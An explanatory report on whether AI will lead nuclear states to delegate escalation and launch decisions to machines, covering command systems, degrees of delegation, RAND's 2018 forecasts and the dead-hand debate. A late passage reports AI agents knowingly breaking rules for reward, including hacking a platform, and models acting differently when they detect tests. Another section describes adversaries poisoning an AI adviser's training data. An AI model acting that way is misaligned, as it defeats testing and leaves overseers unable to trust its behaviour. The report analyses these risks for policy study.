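# Will Advanced AI Push States to Let Machines Decide on Escalation and Nuclear Retaliation?

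## Nuclear deterrence and the degrees of delegation to machines

Every nuclear-armed state has to settle in advance who may order a nuclear strike and how the order will reach its forces if an attack has already begun. Some analysts expect artificial intelligence (AI) to give governments reasons to let a machine make part or all of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Others expect leaders to keep that decision for themselves.

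An intercontinental missile attack may leave as little as 15 to 30 minutes of warning, and a missile from a nearby submarine only a few, according to *On the Precipice*, a study of American nuclear command (Hays 2026). In that time someone has to find out whether the warning is true, choose a response and send the order. The warning may well be false. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system malfunctioned and reported an American attack that did not exist, as Geist and Lohn (2018) recount in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged the alarm false and chose not to alert his superiors, a decision that Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, describes as risky and, as it turned out, correct. There is no time during those minutes to work out who is entitled to make such a judgement, so the state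 has to decide beforehand whether it will be a president, a committee, an officer in a bunker or a machine.

### Deterrence and the two kinds of stability

*The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) defines deterrence as preventing an attack by ensuring that any aggressor would suffer unacceptable harm in retaliation. The United States, for example, deters a Russian strike on its cities by threatening to strike back. Compellence is the attempt to force an adversary to do something it does not want to do, as when a government threatens to use nuclear weapons unless an invading army withdraws from its territory.

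Deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. A missile submarine hidden at sea provides it, because the crew can still fire after the enemy has destroyed every silo and airfield at home. Deterrence also depends on credibility, how far the target of a threat believes it will be carried out. A state's promise to avenge its own cities is easy to believe, but America's Cold War promise to risk nuclear war over western Europe was less so. Denis Healey, a British defence minister, reckoned that five per cent credibility was enough to deter the Russians, but that it took ninety-five per cent to reassure the Europeans.

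Strategists distinguish two conditions under which such threats keep the peace. First-strike stability holds when no state gains by launching a surprise disarming attack. Two rivals with well-hidden submarines have it, since the attacker would still suffer devastating retaliation. Crisis stability holds when a crisis creates little pressure to escalate or strike first. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 strained it because neither leader wanted to look weak.

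These two conditions can conflict, and much of the argument about machines concerns that conflict. Geist and Lohn note that a threat of overwhelming and automatic retaliation is the best protection against an attack out of the blue, but they call the same arrangement "a recipe for disaster" in a crisis. States move their nuclear forces in a crisis to send signals, which makes a misreading more likely, and an automatic response would leave no time to correct it. Automation is also unsuited to compellence, because a government that wants concessions needs to be able to stop once it has them.

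### From the sensor to the launch crew

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, links and procedures that leaders use to detect attacks and to order or withhold nuclear use. By one estimate, the American version has about 250 separate systems (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026). It must satisfy what specialists call the always/never rule, which requires that the weapons always work when the president orders their use and never go off by accident or without that order. Most changes that help meet one half of the rule make the other somewhat harder to meet.

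The process has five stages, starting with detection. Satellites pick up the infrared glow of a rocket within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars then track the missile through the middle of its flight.

The next step is assessment, for which American practice requires "dual phenomenology", or evidence from two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar. Meanwhile, officers and officials hold a series of increasingly serious conferences over secure lines as the evidence gets stronger. The early conferences exist partly to stop mistakes. In 1979 a training tape error at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command, led to a threat assessment conference, but the participants did not go on to the missile attack conference that would have followed a real launch.

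Someone must then decide how to respond. In the United States, that is the president, who proves his identity with codes from a card he keeps with him or nearby, and picks from a set of prepared or specially adapted options. He might launch on warning, before the incoming weapons land, or wait for the first detonations, or ride out the attack and respond afterwards. Hays observes that the United States deliberately leaves adversaries unsure which it would do. The choice matters a good deal for automation, because a state that is willing and able to ride out an attack does not have to decide in fifteen minutes.

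The command centre in the Pentagon then turns the president's choice into short encrypted messages and sends them by several routes at once, including very-low-frequency radio, which penetrates seawater and so reaches submerged submarines. The crews check the message against sealed codes, and a second authorised person has to confirm and act before they can fire.

Other nuclear states arrange the middle of this chain differently. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, contrast the American and Russian systems, which link hundreds of installations to a single decision-maker, with the collective bodies that oversee India's and Pakistan's weapons. They also write that China's system is much simpler and has less Cold War hardware to refit, so China could adopt new technology faster.

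### Authority to decide and the means of carrying the order

American nuclear doctrine has separate terms for the right to give an order and the equipment that delivers it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), the retired lieutenant general John Shanahan describes nuclear command and control (NC2) as the exercise of presidential authority, and NC3 as the means by which the president exercises it. Only the president holds this authority. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces the written policy to 1948, when the National Security Council adopted a paper known as NSC-30 that reserved the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president. Military advisers may advise the president, but once the president has decided, they must transmit the order and carry it out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*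 (2024).

A state can automate much of its nuclear command equipment without giving machines any authority to launch. In the early 1960s the United States developed a rocket that would broadcast launch codes from the sky if leaders could not get their orders out by other means. The rocket would have replaced a broken radio link without changing the president's authority. Saltini and colleagues see a similar role for AI in finding routes for messages through a damaged or jammed network. States that fear an order will not get through can therefore improve their communications. A different fear, that nobody will be alive to give the order, leads towards delegation.

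### Six degrees of delegation

Delegation means giving another person or a machine the authority to make a decision in one's place. Discussions of "AI in nuclear command" often group together very different arrangements, from software that cleans radar data to a computer that can start a war. The following scale separates them.

| Degree | Arrangement | Who makes the last decision to fire | Human in the loop? |
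|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | AI sorts warning data and flags likely false alarms | The leader | Yes |
| Recommending | AI analyses the situation and proposes responses | The leader | Yes |
| Hurried approval | AI proposes a response and a human has very little time to accept or refuse it | The leader | Yes, at least formally |
| Pre-delegation | A subordinate may fire under conditions that the leader stated in advance | The subordinate | Yes |
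| Preset launch | A machine fires when preset conditions are met | Nobody, once the system is on | No |
| Machine judgement | A machine works out for itself which response fits | The machine | No |

A human is in the loop when the machine cannot complete an action until a person approves it. Pre-delegation keeps a human in the loop by this definition, but preset launch does not, because the person who switched the system on, perhaps years before, does not approve the particular launch.

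Filtering is the most familiar of these. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) says that warning systems are already semi-automated, though human operators still interpret the incoming data. It gives the example of machine-learning software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 for the US Space Force, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. The Pentagon has since sought software that merges radar, satellite images, video and intelligence reports into one picture of the threat, according to *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026). New data should produce a result on the screen within five seconds, preferably two, with a confidence estimate, according to *Пентагон хоче ШІ для ППО, який аналізуватиме ракети й дрони* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. The software is intended for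 missile defence, not nuclear retaliation, but the Pentagon wants it to support uses that range from helping an analyst to automated control, so a single product could serve at several degrees of delegation.

Recommending goes further because the software now proposes responses. Geist and Lohn considered an AI that would advise on escalation but have no connection to the launchers, and thought it plausible by 2040 for at least some parts of the decision. The idea is no longer remote for conventional war, where Tucker (2026) describes a tool of this type in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*. For nuclear weapons, Saltini and colleagues sketch how the parts would work together. Sensors would detect a launch, decision-support software would assemble the evidence and estimate where the missile is going, and targeting software would reorder the list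 of targets to match.

Hurried approval may involve the same software, and the person approving keeps the same formal authority. But they no longer have time to look at the evidence independently, and they may also be subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

Pre-delegation does not require a computer. British prime ministers write "letters of last resort" to the captains of the country's missile submarines, telling them what to do if all communications are lost. Hays finds no public evidence that American submarines carry anything similar. Pre-delegation can also be partly automated. The Soviet Perimeter system reportedly passes launch authority to officers in the field automatically but leaves the firing to them.

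The standard example of preset launch is a thought experiment. In the late 1950s the strategist Herman Kahn imagined "doomsday machines", computers programmed to recognise unacceptable provocations and retaliate against them. He meant them to illustrate how not to conduct nuclear strategy. Machine judgement would differ from Kahn's device because nobody would have specified beforehand which provocation leads to which response.

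### Fixed rules and learned judgement

A fixed rule might order a launch if satellites and radar both report more than a hundred warheads and the leadership does not answer for ten minutes. An engineer can read the rule, test it and know what the machine will do with any given input. But the inputs can be wrong, as they were in 1983, and the machine will then reliably take the wrong action. An adversary who learns the rule can also exploit it by sending ninety warheads or provoking the other side in ways the rule does not cover.

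A learned system, such as a neural network, gets its behaviour from examples and may cope with situations that no rule-writer foresaw. There has never been a nuclear exchange to learn from, so developers would have to train such a system on simulations, wargames and exercises, as Geist and Lohn point out. They add that human decision-makers lack real experience for the same reason. They also warn that an adversary can mislead a fully trained system by manipulating its inputs, sometimes without any access to the system. In image recognition, researchers have done this with changes too small for a person to notice.

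How much of the decision a machine controls does not depend on whether it is a learned system or follows fixed rules. Northrop Grumman's filter is a learned system at the lowest degree of delegation, while Kahn's machine controlled the entire decision using only fixed rules. Automated launch therefore does not require advanced AI. But advanced AI could change how much leaders trust the warning data fed to such a machine, and whether they come to see machine judgement as a serious option.

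### Pressure and adoption

Leaders are under pressure to delegate to machines when they see a benefit in doing so. They may think that a machine would respond in time, survive an attack that killed them, or make their threats more believable. A leader who wrongly believes that software interprets radar data better than officers do is still under pressure. A real advantage creates no pressure if nobody in government has noticed it.

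A government adopts machine delegation when it changes its rules or installs a system. It may not do so even when delegation offers a benefit. Leaders may care more about keeping control, distrust the machine, or find that another command aircraft solves the problem at less risk.

Most evidence bears either on whether leaders have a reason to automate nuclear decisions or on whether they will, but not both. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. If they are right, leaders have a reason to automate, though they may still choose not to. Shanahan, writing about adoption in September 2025, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures, though states could still be strongly tempted to do so. He expected adoption to become more likely without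 agreements or norms against it.

Claims that AI has been adopted should also specify how much is delegated to it. Two months before Shanahan's article, Saltini and colleagues had judged it highly likely that integration was already under way. They based this partly on OpenAI and Anthropic's work with the American nuclear-weapons authorities, which is weak evidence because testing a model on research tasks at a weapons laboratory does not put it into the chain of command. Their better evidence was the 2025 testimony of General Anthony Cotton, the head of US Strategic Command, who called AI "central" to modernising NC3. He was referring to data processing, information-sharing and decision support, with human judgement as the final authority. In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* described the integration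 of AI into nuclear systems as a fact.

The specific uses these accounts describe are mostly filtering and recommending, which a government can want for ordinary reasons. In a crisis, analysts have more sensor data than they can read, and software that helps them read it takes no authority away from anyone. The spread of such tools is therefore weak evidence that leaders feel drawn to automated launch.

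## What RAND's 2018 study and later forecasts predicted

In April 2018, Geist and Lohn of the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, published an early forecast of how far states would go beyond such tools by 2040. At least one later forecaster repeated their central argument in firmer words, so agreement among the forecasts is weaker evidence than it may seem.

### Three workshops in 2017

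RAND held three workshops in May and June 2017. Sixteen people, many of them RAND researchers, attended the first in Santa Monica. They began with politics because they assumed that the future balance among states is easier to predict than AI. In one scenario, Pakistan's use of tactical nuclear weapons made India withdraw an invading force. In another, a collapsing North Korean regime attacked South Korea, Japan and China. The participants worked out what forces each country would have and then looked for uses of AI that might interest a nuclear state. They assumed that the weapons would resemble those already in development, because armed forces buy equipment slowly, but that AI could change much faster.

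Nineteen people came to the second workshop, in San Francisco. Seven said they worked in AI, five in national security, three in both and four in neither. They disagreed considerably about whether AI should advise leaders in a nuclear crisis. Some wanted to keep the task under strictly human control, and others thought that was unrealistic. They also disagreed about whether AI could track an enemy's hidden missiles. A group made up mainly of nuclear specialists thought it could. A group that included a prominent AI researcher thought states could fool it, because most learning systems are open to manipulation.

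The last workshop, near Washington, had fifteen participants, including officials from the Army, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the State Department. One subgroup suggested that a future AI could run an arms control regime, monitoring compliance and ruling on violations without human input. This would also delegate a decision to a machine, though a very different one from whether to escalate or retaliate.

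Geist and Lohn published their impression of where people at these meetings agreed, but no votes or probabilities. They also warned that the AI engineers who came were probably more interested in safety than most of their profession, so people who expected AI to change little may have been underrepresented.

### Four futures and three camps

The participants were familiar with four schools of thought about AI progress. In the first and most dramatic, machines become superintelligent and far surpass people, perhaps within hours. In the second, a "limited breakout", AI improves suddenly but remains worse than people in some respects. In the third, AI reaches much the same point through continuous incremental progress, which Geist and Lohn called arguably the most plausible reading of recent trends. In the fourth, AI might level off once current techniques mature. The study's text calls this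 last future a plateau, but its summary table lists an "AI winter" instead. Geist and Lohn distinguish the two because research kept advancing during past winters while funding and interest fell.

The participants had little to say about superintelligence, which they thought would either save humanity from nuclear war or have many other ways to destroy humanity. They concentrated on breakout and incremental progress, where AI does some things better than people but still makes mistakes. Their opinions about these cases fell into three camps.

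The group Geist and Lohn called Complacents expected AI to have little effect on the nuclear balance, even by 2040. They thought sensors would never supply enough data and no algorithm could reliably tell real missiles from decoys. They also tended to see escalation as an "AI-complete" problem, meaning a machine could judge it better than people only if it had already surpassed them in general intelligence.

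Alarmists expected AI to make existing forces vulnerable or to upset the balance in some other way. A few participants had seen earlier attempts to write algorithms for related military tasks, and they were uneasy because the programs worked badly and didn't account for emotional and ethical considerations. Some Alarmists would never entrust any part of a nuclear decision to an algorithm. They added that even a system that works poorly can be dangerous, because a rival that believes AI can find its missiles may strike first or build more of them.

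Subversionists focused on how easily an opponent can trick AI, which they thought could either strengthen or weaken stability. A state has less reason to fear for its missiles if it is confident that it can fool the enemy's tracking software, but it may decide that it can get away with a surprise attack if it is confident that it can fool the enemy's warning software.

A person could belong to more than one camp, because the camps were partly addressing different questions. The Complacents mostly discussed what AI would be able to do, while the Subversionists mostly discussed what an enemy could do to it. No camp's position amounted to a prediction that governments would delegate decisions to AI. The study takes up that possibility in its discussion of AI as a "trusted adviser".

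### From advice to influence

Geist and Lohn thought it unlikely that anyone would put AI in direct control of "domestic", that is American, launchers or command systems. But they expected AI to become more prominent in escalation "and even launch decisions" through the advice it gave. On the scale of six degrees, they expected wider use of AI for recommendations, and doubted that the United States would adopt either of the two degrees with no human in the loop. They did not make the same prediction for Russia. Their study opens with Status-6, a Russian nuclear-armed underwater drone that would need some autonomy because communicating underwater is difficult.

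Their argument begins with games. AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, had recently beaten the world champion at Go, a board game in which players take turns and every move is clearly defined. The company was already working on StarCraft, a computer game in which players manage logistics and infrastructure as well as fighting. Although both games are far simpler than nuclear war, Geist and Lohn thought it reasonable to expect that by 2040 an AI might play parts of military wargames at a superhuman level.

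Once an AI had shown this ability, they wrote, commanders would probably rate its suggestions as highly as those of human advisers, or higher. A president who trusts the machine more than the generals will tend to do what it recommends, even though the president's formal authority is unchanged.

Geist and Lohn become more confident with each prediction. They write that superhuman wargaming "does not seem unreasonable", that the trust is "likely", and that the larger role in decisions will "almost certainly" come. If the larger role depended entirely on the wargaming and the trust, it could not be more probable than either. Some of their confidence in it presumably comes from their observation that computer programs, simulations and data analysis already inform leaders' decisions.

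The step from ability to trust is the most open to doubt. Anyone can tell who won a game from its rules and score, but no president can check a machine's record in nuclear crises. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani asked whether a president would believe an AI that claimed to know where all of China's nuclear weapons were, or would doubt that the system was foolproof. Geist and Lohn, who did not claim that trust would be wise, described a "chasm" between nuclear war and the routine tasks, such as choosing a driving route, for which people learn to rely on AI.

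Geist and Lohn also noticed that participants split roughly by generation. Some were convinced that people would never let a computer influence decisions about nuclear war, while others could easily imagine growing comfortable with it. From this they inferred that the people in charge by 2040 would be more willing to give up some control. The evidence is thin, and they called it anecdotal. Their inference also depends on people who are relaxed about machine advice early in their careers staying relaxed once they are responsible for the weapons.

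### The riskiest period

The participants agreed that the danger would be greatest just after AI enabled a new capability, such as tracking missiles or advising on escalation. Errors and misunderstandings are relatively likely in this break-in period. If the capability arrived in peacetime, engineers might have time to improve it and users to learn its limits. Geist and Lohn suggested that such a system, though still fallible, would eventually make fewer mistakes than people do and so make the nuclear balance more stable.

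In the meantime, mistaken beliefs about the adviser could do harm. The state using it might think it worked when it did not, or an enemy might attack because it wrongly believed it had found a pattern of launches that the AI would classify as harmless. The enemy could prepare such a trick years ahead by behaving in ways that put a false precedent into the training data. Geist and Lohn therefore wanted any such adviser to be rigorously tested, with people playing the enemy. They even considered sharing a well-tested adviser with the enemy so that both sides would know what it was likely to recommend, but the enemy could then go right up to the threshold for escalation without crossing it.

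Governments may turn to machine strategists well before the machines are reliable. In a companion article, *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?*, Lohn and Geist (2018) wrote that countries might be tempted to build them after AI's victories at Go and poker, but judged machines that could reliably do the job to be "still far off in the future".

### What later forecasters added

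James Johnson's *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines* (2022) is the closest successor to the RAND study. Johnson thought it unlikely that commanders would knowingly give machines authority over nuclear launch, but expected AI to play a larger part in supporting strategic decisions. This agrees with Geist and Lohn but adds little independent support, since Johnson took the argument about superhuman wargaming and trust from them. In his footnote, he wrote that "AI experts predict" what Geist and Lohn had only called not unreasonable.

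Johnson expected that the first states to automate would be authoritarian ones that doubt their arsenals would survive an attack, such as North Korea or perhaps China. A ruler who fears a coup might prefer a machine because he would have to trust fewer officers. Elected leaders must answer to voters and allies, which should make them more reluctant. The argument is plausible, but little supports it so far. Johnson found no unambiguous open-source evidence that China was using AI in its nuclear command or planned to. According to Geist and Lohn, Soviet leaders guarded their launch authority as closely as American leaders did. And in 2019 two Americans, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, publicly proposed an automated retaliation system for their own country.

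Onderco and Zutt, in *Emerging technology and nuclear security* (2021), surveyed 85 experts and interviewed 14 decision-makers, and concluded that emerging technologies increase nuclear risk but also create opportunities for disarmament. The VCDNP web page for a talk they gave in 2020, *Emerging Technology and Nuclear Security*, gives the number of experts as 427, not 85. It reports that the vast majority thought AI, cyber capabilities and hypersonic weapons were all destabilising, and that they ranked hypersonic weapons as the most disruptive. These findings are weak evidence about delegation, because an expert could consider AI destabilising for another reason, such as the threat it poses to submarines, and still expect every president to keep the launch decision.

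Linda Jaeck's *Assessing Challenges and Opportunities in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) came closer to the question, with a questionnaire adapted from theirs. Jaeck approached 145 experts, mostly outside the West, and received 11 usable responses. About half the respondents thought AI had the potential to carry out strategic tasks. Some said it depended on what states were willing to delegate, which a forecast would have to predict.

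In 2025, Shanahan wrote that AI would probably enter NC3 systems over the next decade and play a larger part in supporting decisions.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung went further than any of these. They discuss the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the most competent people at most cognitive tasks. A country in such a race might be overtaken, provoke a war or lose control of the AI. They treat delegation as part of the risk of war. The race would speed up military AI and leave less time to decide in a crisis, and states might respond by handing launch decisions to machines. Several governments have given assurances against this, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to them. Automation might appeal especially to weaker states that are losing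 ground.

Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" as a precedent. It is weaker than they suggest because, as Geist and Lohn report, the Soviet Union seems to have rejected the fully automatic version in favour of Perimeter. On delegation, Rendall and colleagues also rely heavily on a later book by Johnson. The same argument therefore passed from the RAND workshops to Johnson and then to the 2026 paper, and it would be a mistake to count it as three separate forecasts.

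Most of these authors wrote that something "might" or "could" happen. Later events can hardly disprove such claims, so the table gives firmer versions of them.

| Forecast | Claim that could prove true or false | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Geist and Lohn, on control | By 2040 the United States has not given AI direct control of nuclear launchers | An American system that can fire without a further human decision |
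| Geist and Lohn, on advice | By 2040 commanders give AI advice on escalation at least as much weight as human advice | Commanders have capable AI advisers and routinely overrule them |
| Johnson | Insecure authoritarian states automate their nuclear forces before democracies do | A democracy goes first |
| Onderco and Zutt | Emerging technologies raise nuclear risk overall | They prevent more false alarms and misjudgements than they cause |
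| Shanahan | By about 2035 AI is part of NC3 and supports nuclear decisions | Nuclear states keep AI out or remove it |
| Rendall and colleagues | The AI race leads at least one nuclear state, probably a weaker one, to delegate launch | The race continues for years and no state delegates |

The claims about AI advice will be the hardest to check, because nobody outside the room may ever learn how much a machine's recommendation affected a president. Spies or defectors might reveal an automated launcher, since it is a physical system.

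### AI progress since 2018

Geist and Lohn allowed more than two decades for AI to become good enough to advise on escalation. AI reached the next milestone they named within a year, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat one of the world's leading StarCraft players in early 2019. Johnson, who recounts the victory, doubted that this success would carry over to anything as unpredictable as nuclear command.

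In 2018 most AI experts did not see superintelligence as imminent or inevitable, and Johnson wrote that most researchers thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was at least several decades away, if it came at all. Rendall and colleagues report that by October 2026 many experts expected AGI within a decade and a few maintained that it had already arrived. AI coding agents had taken on a crucial role in building AI. AI progress has not plateaued, and AI has moved well along the path that Geist and Lohn considered most plausible, ahead of their schedule.

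This weakens the Complacents' forecast most. They expected that no machine would handle escalation well by 2040 because the task required general intelligence, which seemed remote. If general intelligence is close, the same reasoning suggests that capable machine advisers are close too. Their doubts about data have held up better. Smarter software cannot recover what a sensor never recorded, and, as AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out, training data is still lacking.

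The Subversionists' concern also persists. Rendall and colleagues cite extensive evidence that clever adversaries can still manipulate frontier systems. The concern extends to the information people receive, and NTI (2025) interviewed 32 experts after its advisers warned that keeping a human in the loop may be "necessary but insufficient" if AI makes that information unreliable.

The three camps worried about machines that were incompetent or that an enemy had tricked. Rendall and colleagues describe a newer problem, AI systems that knowingly break rules in pursuit of a reward, and cite the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. They add that frontier systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour in response. This weakens the remedy that Geist and Lohn proposed, because an adviser that behaves well in a test may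 behave differently in a crisis.

Faster progress therefore supports the part of the 2018 forecast that concerned ability, and makes it reasonable to expect leaders to face the choice about machine advisers well before 2040. It does not show that leaders will trust those advisers, let alone allow a machine to launch nuclear weapons. An AI that excels at programming may not be good at judging a frightened adversary, and even a leader who accepts that a machine has better judgment may refuse to give up the decision.

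Geist and Lohn hoped that states could let a new capability mature before relying on it, but rapid AI progress also makes that harder. A government that keeps replacing its AI adviser with a more capable model has to learn a new set of faults each time. If it waits until it understands one model thoroughly, its commanders will be using an old one, and they may believe the enemy has something better.

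## Shorter warning times and the demand for speed

A government may want a machine for its speed even if it does not fully trust the machine's judgement. Lowther and McGiffin (2019) made the best-known version of this argument in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*. They feared that new Russian and Chinese weapons would soon leave an American president too little time to respond to an attack, and suggested that the United States might need an automated response system that used AI.

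Lowther and McGiffin wrote that Soviet bombers in the 1950s would have taken hours to reach the United States. Missiles cut this to about 30 minutes from a silo in Russia and about 15 from a submarine, but American leaders remained confident that they could act in time. Lowther and McGiffin expected the next cut to be harder to adapt to. They quoted a RAND engineer who said that a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at about five times the speed of sound under its own power, might strike six minutes after launch. They also worried that an enemy could use stealthy cruise missiles, which fly low and take indirect routes, to destroy command centres and communications before the main attack.

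In Lowther and McGiffin's article, the engineer's six minutes was the missile's entire flight, but they later wrote that a president might have at most six minutes to decide. An attack that takes half an hour to arrive could leave that much time for the decision, but one that arrives in six minutes would probably leave none.

### Where the thirty minutes go

If a president wants to launch the silo missiles before they are hit, the time to decide is the incoming warheads' flight time minus the time every other step takes. Bruce Blair, a former launch control officer, estimated that the war room would execute an order in about a minute and that the Minuteman missiles would leave their silos in two minutes, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). He also thought the president would have at most ten minutes to decide, as The Japan Times (2017) reported. That leaves 17 minutes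 or more for detecting the attack, assessing it, and finding and briefing the president. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates that the president would have two or three minutes at best.

| Stage | Minutes out of 30 | What AI could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, assessment and briefing | At least 17 (Blair), about 24 (Lewis) | Merging sensor data, dismissing false alarms, preparing the briefing | Radar has to wait for the missile to rise above the horizon, and the president may be asleep |
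| Decision | At most 10 (Blair), 2 to 3 (Lewis) | Comparing the options | The president's own thinking |
| Sending the order | About 1 | Very little | Checking that the order is genuine |
| Launch from silos | About 2 | Very little | Two people have to act |

AI could save the most time in the first stage, and any minutes it saved there would go to the president. If software made assessment five minutes faster, Blair's ten minutes would become fifteen and Lewis's two or three would become seven or eight. The other way to save much time is to remove the president's deliberation, which the rest of the procedure exists to make possible.

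The problem may not be new, because the margin was very thin long before hypersonic weapons. On Blair's figures, the stages other than the decision take about 20 minutes, which is longer than the 15-minute flight of a missile from a nearby submarine. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, the procedure leaves enough time in theory, so officials would presumably hurry some stages or combine them.

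### Three alternatives and a fourth

Lowther and McGiffin first considered three ways of coping without an AI system. One was for the United States to build a sturdier second-strike force, for instance by moving land-based missiles by road and rail, and decide on a response after absorbing the attack. They objected that this meant accepting many American deaths and perhaps the loss of the country's leaders. It would also disrupt a modernisation plan already expected to cost $494 billion over a decade.

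Another possibility was preemption, in which the president would strike first if better intelligence revealed that an enemy was preparing to attack. Lowther and McGiffin called this "antithetical to American values" but thought it might be preferable to the destruction of the country.

Their third alternative was for the United States to station missiles close to the adversary's borders or coasts, so that the adversary's leaders would have as little time to respond as the president. Both sides might then prefer to negotiate. Lowther and McGiffin credited this kind of pressure with producing the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles on land. They conceded that the approach would fail if one nuclear power, such as China, refused to take part.

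Under the fourth option, the president would decide in advance how to respond to various attacks. An AI system would then detect an attack, choose the approved response that fitted it and direct the forces. This falls between preset launch and machine judgement on the scale of six degrees, because the machine would choose among responses that people had set. Lowther and McGiffin were less sure of this system than their title suggests, writing that AI might ease the time pressure "to a small degree". They said they were less concerned with which option the country chose than with whether it did something about shrinking decision time.

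### The replies

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, disputed the threat itself. Russia's new Avangard glider manoeuvres in flight, but over a long route it is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it gives leaders more warning. They would know roughly how many weapons were coming, though not where each would land. Submarine-launched cruise missiles had been able to surprise Washington for decades, and the government had responded by dispersing its leaders. O'Brien did not separately address the hypersonic cruise missile, the source of the six-minute figure, so he weakened the claim of a new danger but did not fully refute it.

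Other critics accepted that time might be short but objected to automation as the remedy. CSIS's *Bad Idea* asked what level of confidence would be acceptable before a machine launched nuclear weapons, 95 per cent or 99. Even a detector that misjudged only one harmless event in a hundred would report a false attack about every three months if it examined one such event a day.

Reiner and Wehsener (2019), in *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control*, thought the argument about a dead hand was distracting people from where AI was likely to be used. They identified 99 American nuclear command systems from public sources and, after interviewing experts, judged about 39 per cent of them to be plausible candidates for deep learning, the technique behind most recent AI. Many were radios and signal processors. They applied the same percentage to the whole network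 and estimated that it contained 93 or more candidates, which assumes that the systems missing from public sources resemble the 99 they identified. None of the designers they spoke to had said they intended to use deep learning in these systems.

Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, had read the proposal for a dead hand. He answered, "No. We do not," according to Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019).

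Lowther (2019) replied to the critics that October in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*. He complained that they had attacked a straw man, since AI was only one of four options, and that they expected perfection from machines but not from people. He wrote that nuclear command had avoided disaster through layers of checks and that an AI system would need layers too. The normal sequence is to detect an attack, decide on a response and direct the forces, but he could easily imagine time pressure putting the decision first. He thought competition with Russia and China might force this on American leaders who were then confident that it would never happen.

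Lowther's prediction has not come true so far. He and McGiffin renewed their call in March 2024 in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published by War on the Rocks. But Scharre and Depp (2026) reported in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that AI in nuclear operations was "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was more interested in using it for planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Lowther had expected the matter to be settled over about a decade, and a few years of that period remain.

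### What a state loses by waiting

A president has to decide within minutes only if waiting longer would mean losing something valuable. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019), in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, studied this problem at the request of Congress, using 33 interviews, a workshop and two tabletop exercises. They found that a president would have to choose between using nuclear weapons and losing them only when there is a warning that some of the country's nuclear forces are under threat, no way to move those forces to safety, and enough time to fire them before they are lost.

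Silo missiles can meet all three conditions. Submarines on patrol are very hard to find and can take evasive action, and bombers can take off if the warning comes early enough. The pressure also depends on what would survive. If an enemy attacked a few silos, the United States would still have hundreds of land-based missiles as well as its bombers and submarines. Chambers and colleagues thought the pressure would be high only in a massive attack that seemed likely to succeed, and that only Russia had enough weapons to consider one. Even Russia would almost certainly fail to destroy the submarines at sea. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, similarly quoted the political scientist Michael Horowitz as saying that a country with a secure second strike can probably absorb changes in the speed of an attack.

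This greatly weakens the argument from speed, at least for the United States. A president might still fear losing the command system, since submarines are of little use if nobody can order them to fire. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) warned that if the president died before acting, it would be very difficult to get a usable decision from a successor. A machine would help with that problem by surviving the attack, so it would not need to be fast.

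Chambers and colleagues also described a reason for haste other than saving one's own weapons. In a war with North Korea, the United States might want to destroy North Korean missiles before they could be launched. Every hour of delay could then lead to more deaths, even if American retaliation remained certain. Secure submarines therefore let a state wait before retaliating, but a strike meant to disarm the enemy is still urgent.

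States with few weapons and nearby enemies have more reason to worry. According to JAPCC's *The Evolving Context for Deterrence*, hypersonic missiles are a particular problem in Europe because Russian bases are close. Its proposed remedy is again a secure second strike, which would let a government wait and find out whether the missile was nuclear or conventional. An automatic system that responded before impact would act without that information.

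### How better warning could give leaders more time

Hays argues that AI could make warning data clearer and so leave time for longer discussions among more people. It might identify an apparent missile as space debris or reflected sunlight before anyone had woken the president.

Larger gains may be possible before anything is launched. Chambers and colleagues recommended better ways of spotting preparations for an attack, so that officials could start working on their options earlier. O'Brien gives an example from 1962 of what can go wrong without them. American intelligence had photographs of a Soviet cargo ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, loading at a naval base that stored nuclear warheads, and others of it unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the photographs until January 1963. In the meantime, American military leaders were planning to bomb and invade an island that probably had nuclear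 warheads on it. Software that connected the photographs within a day would have helped President Kennedy more than a few minutes saved after a launch.

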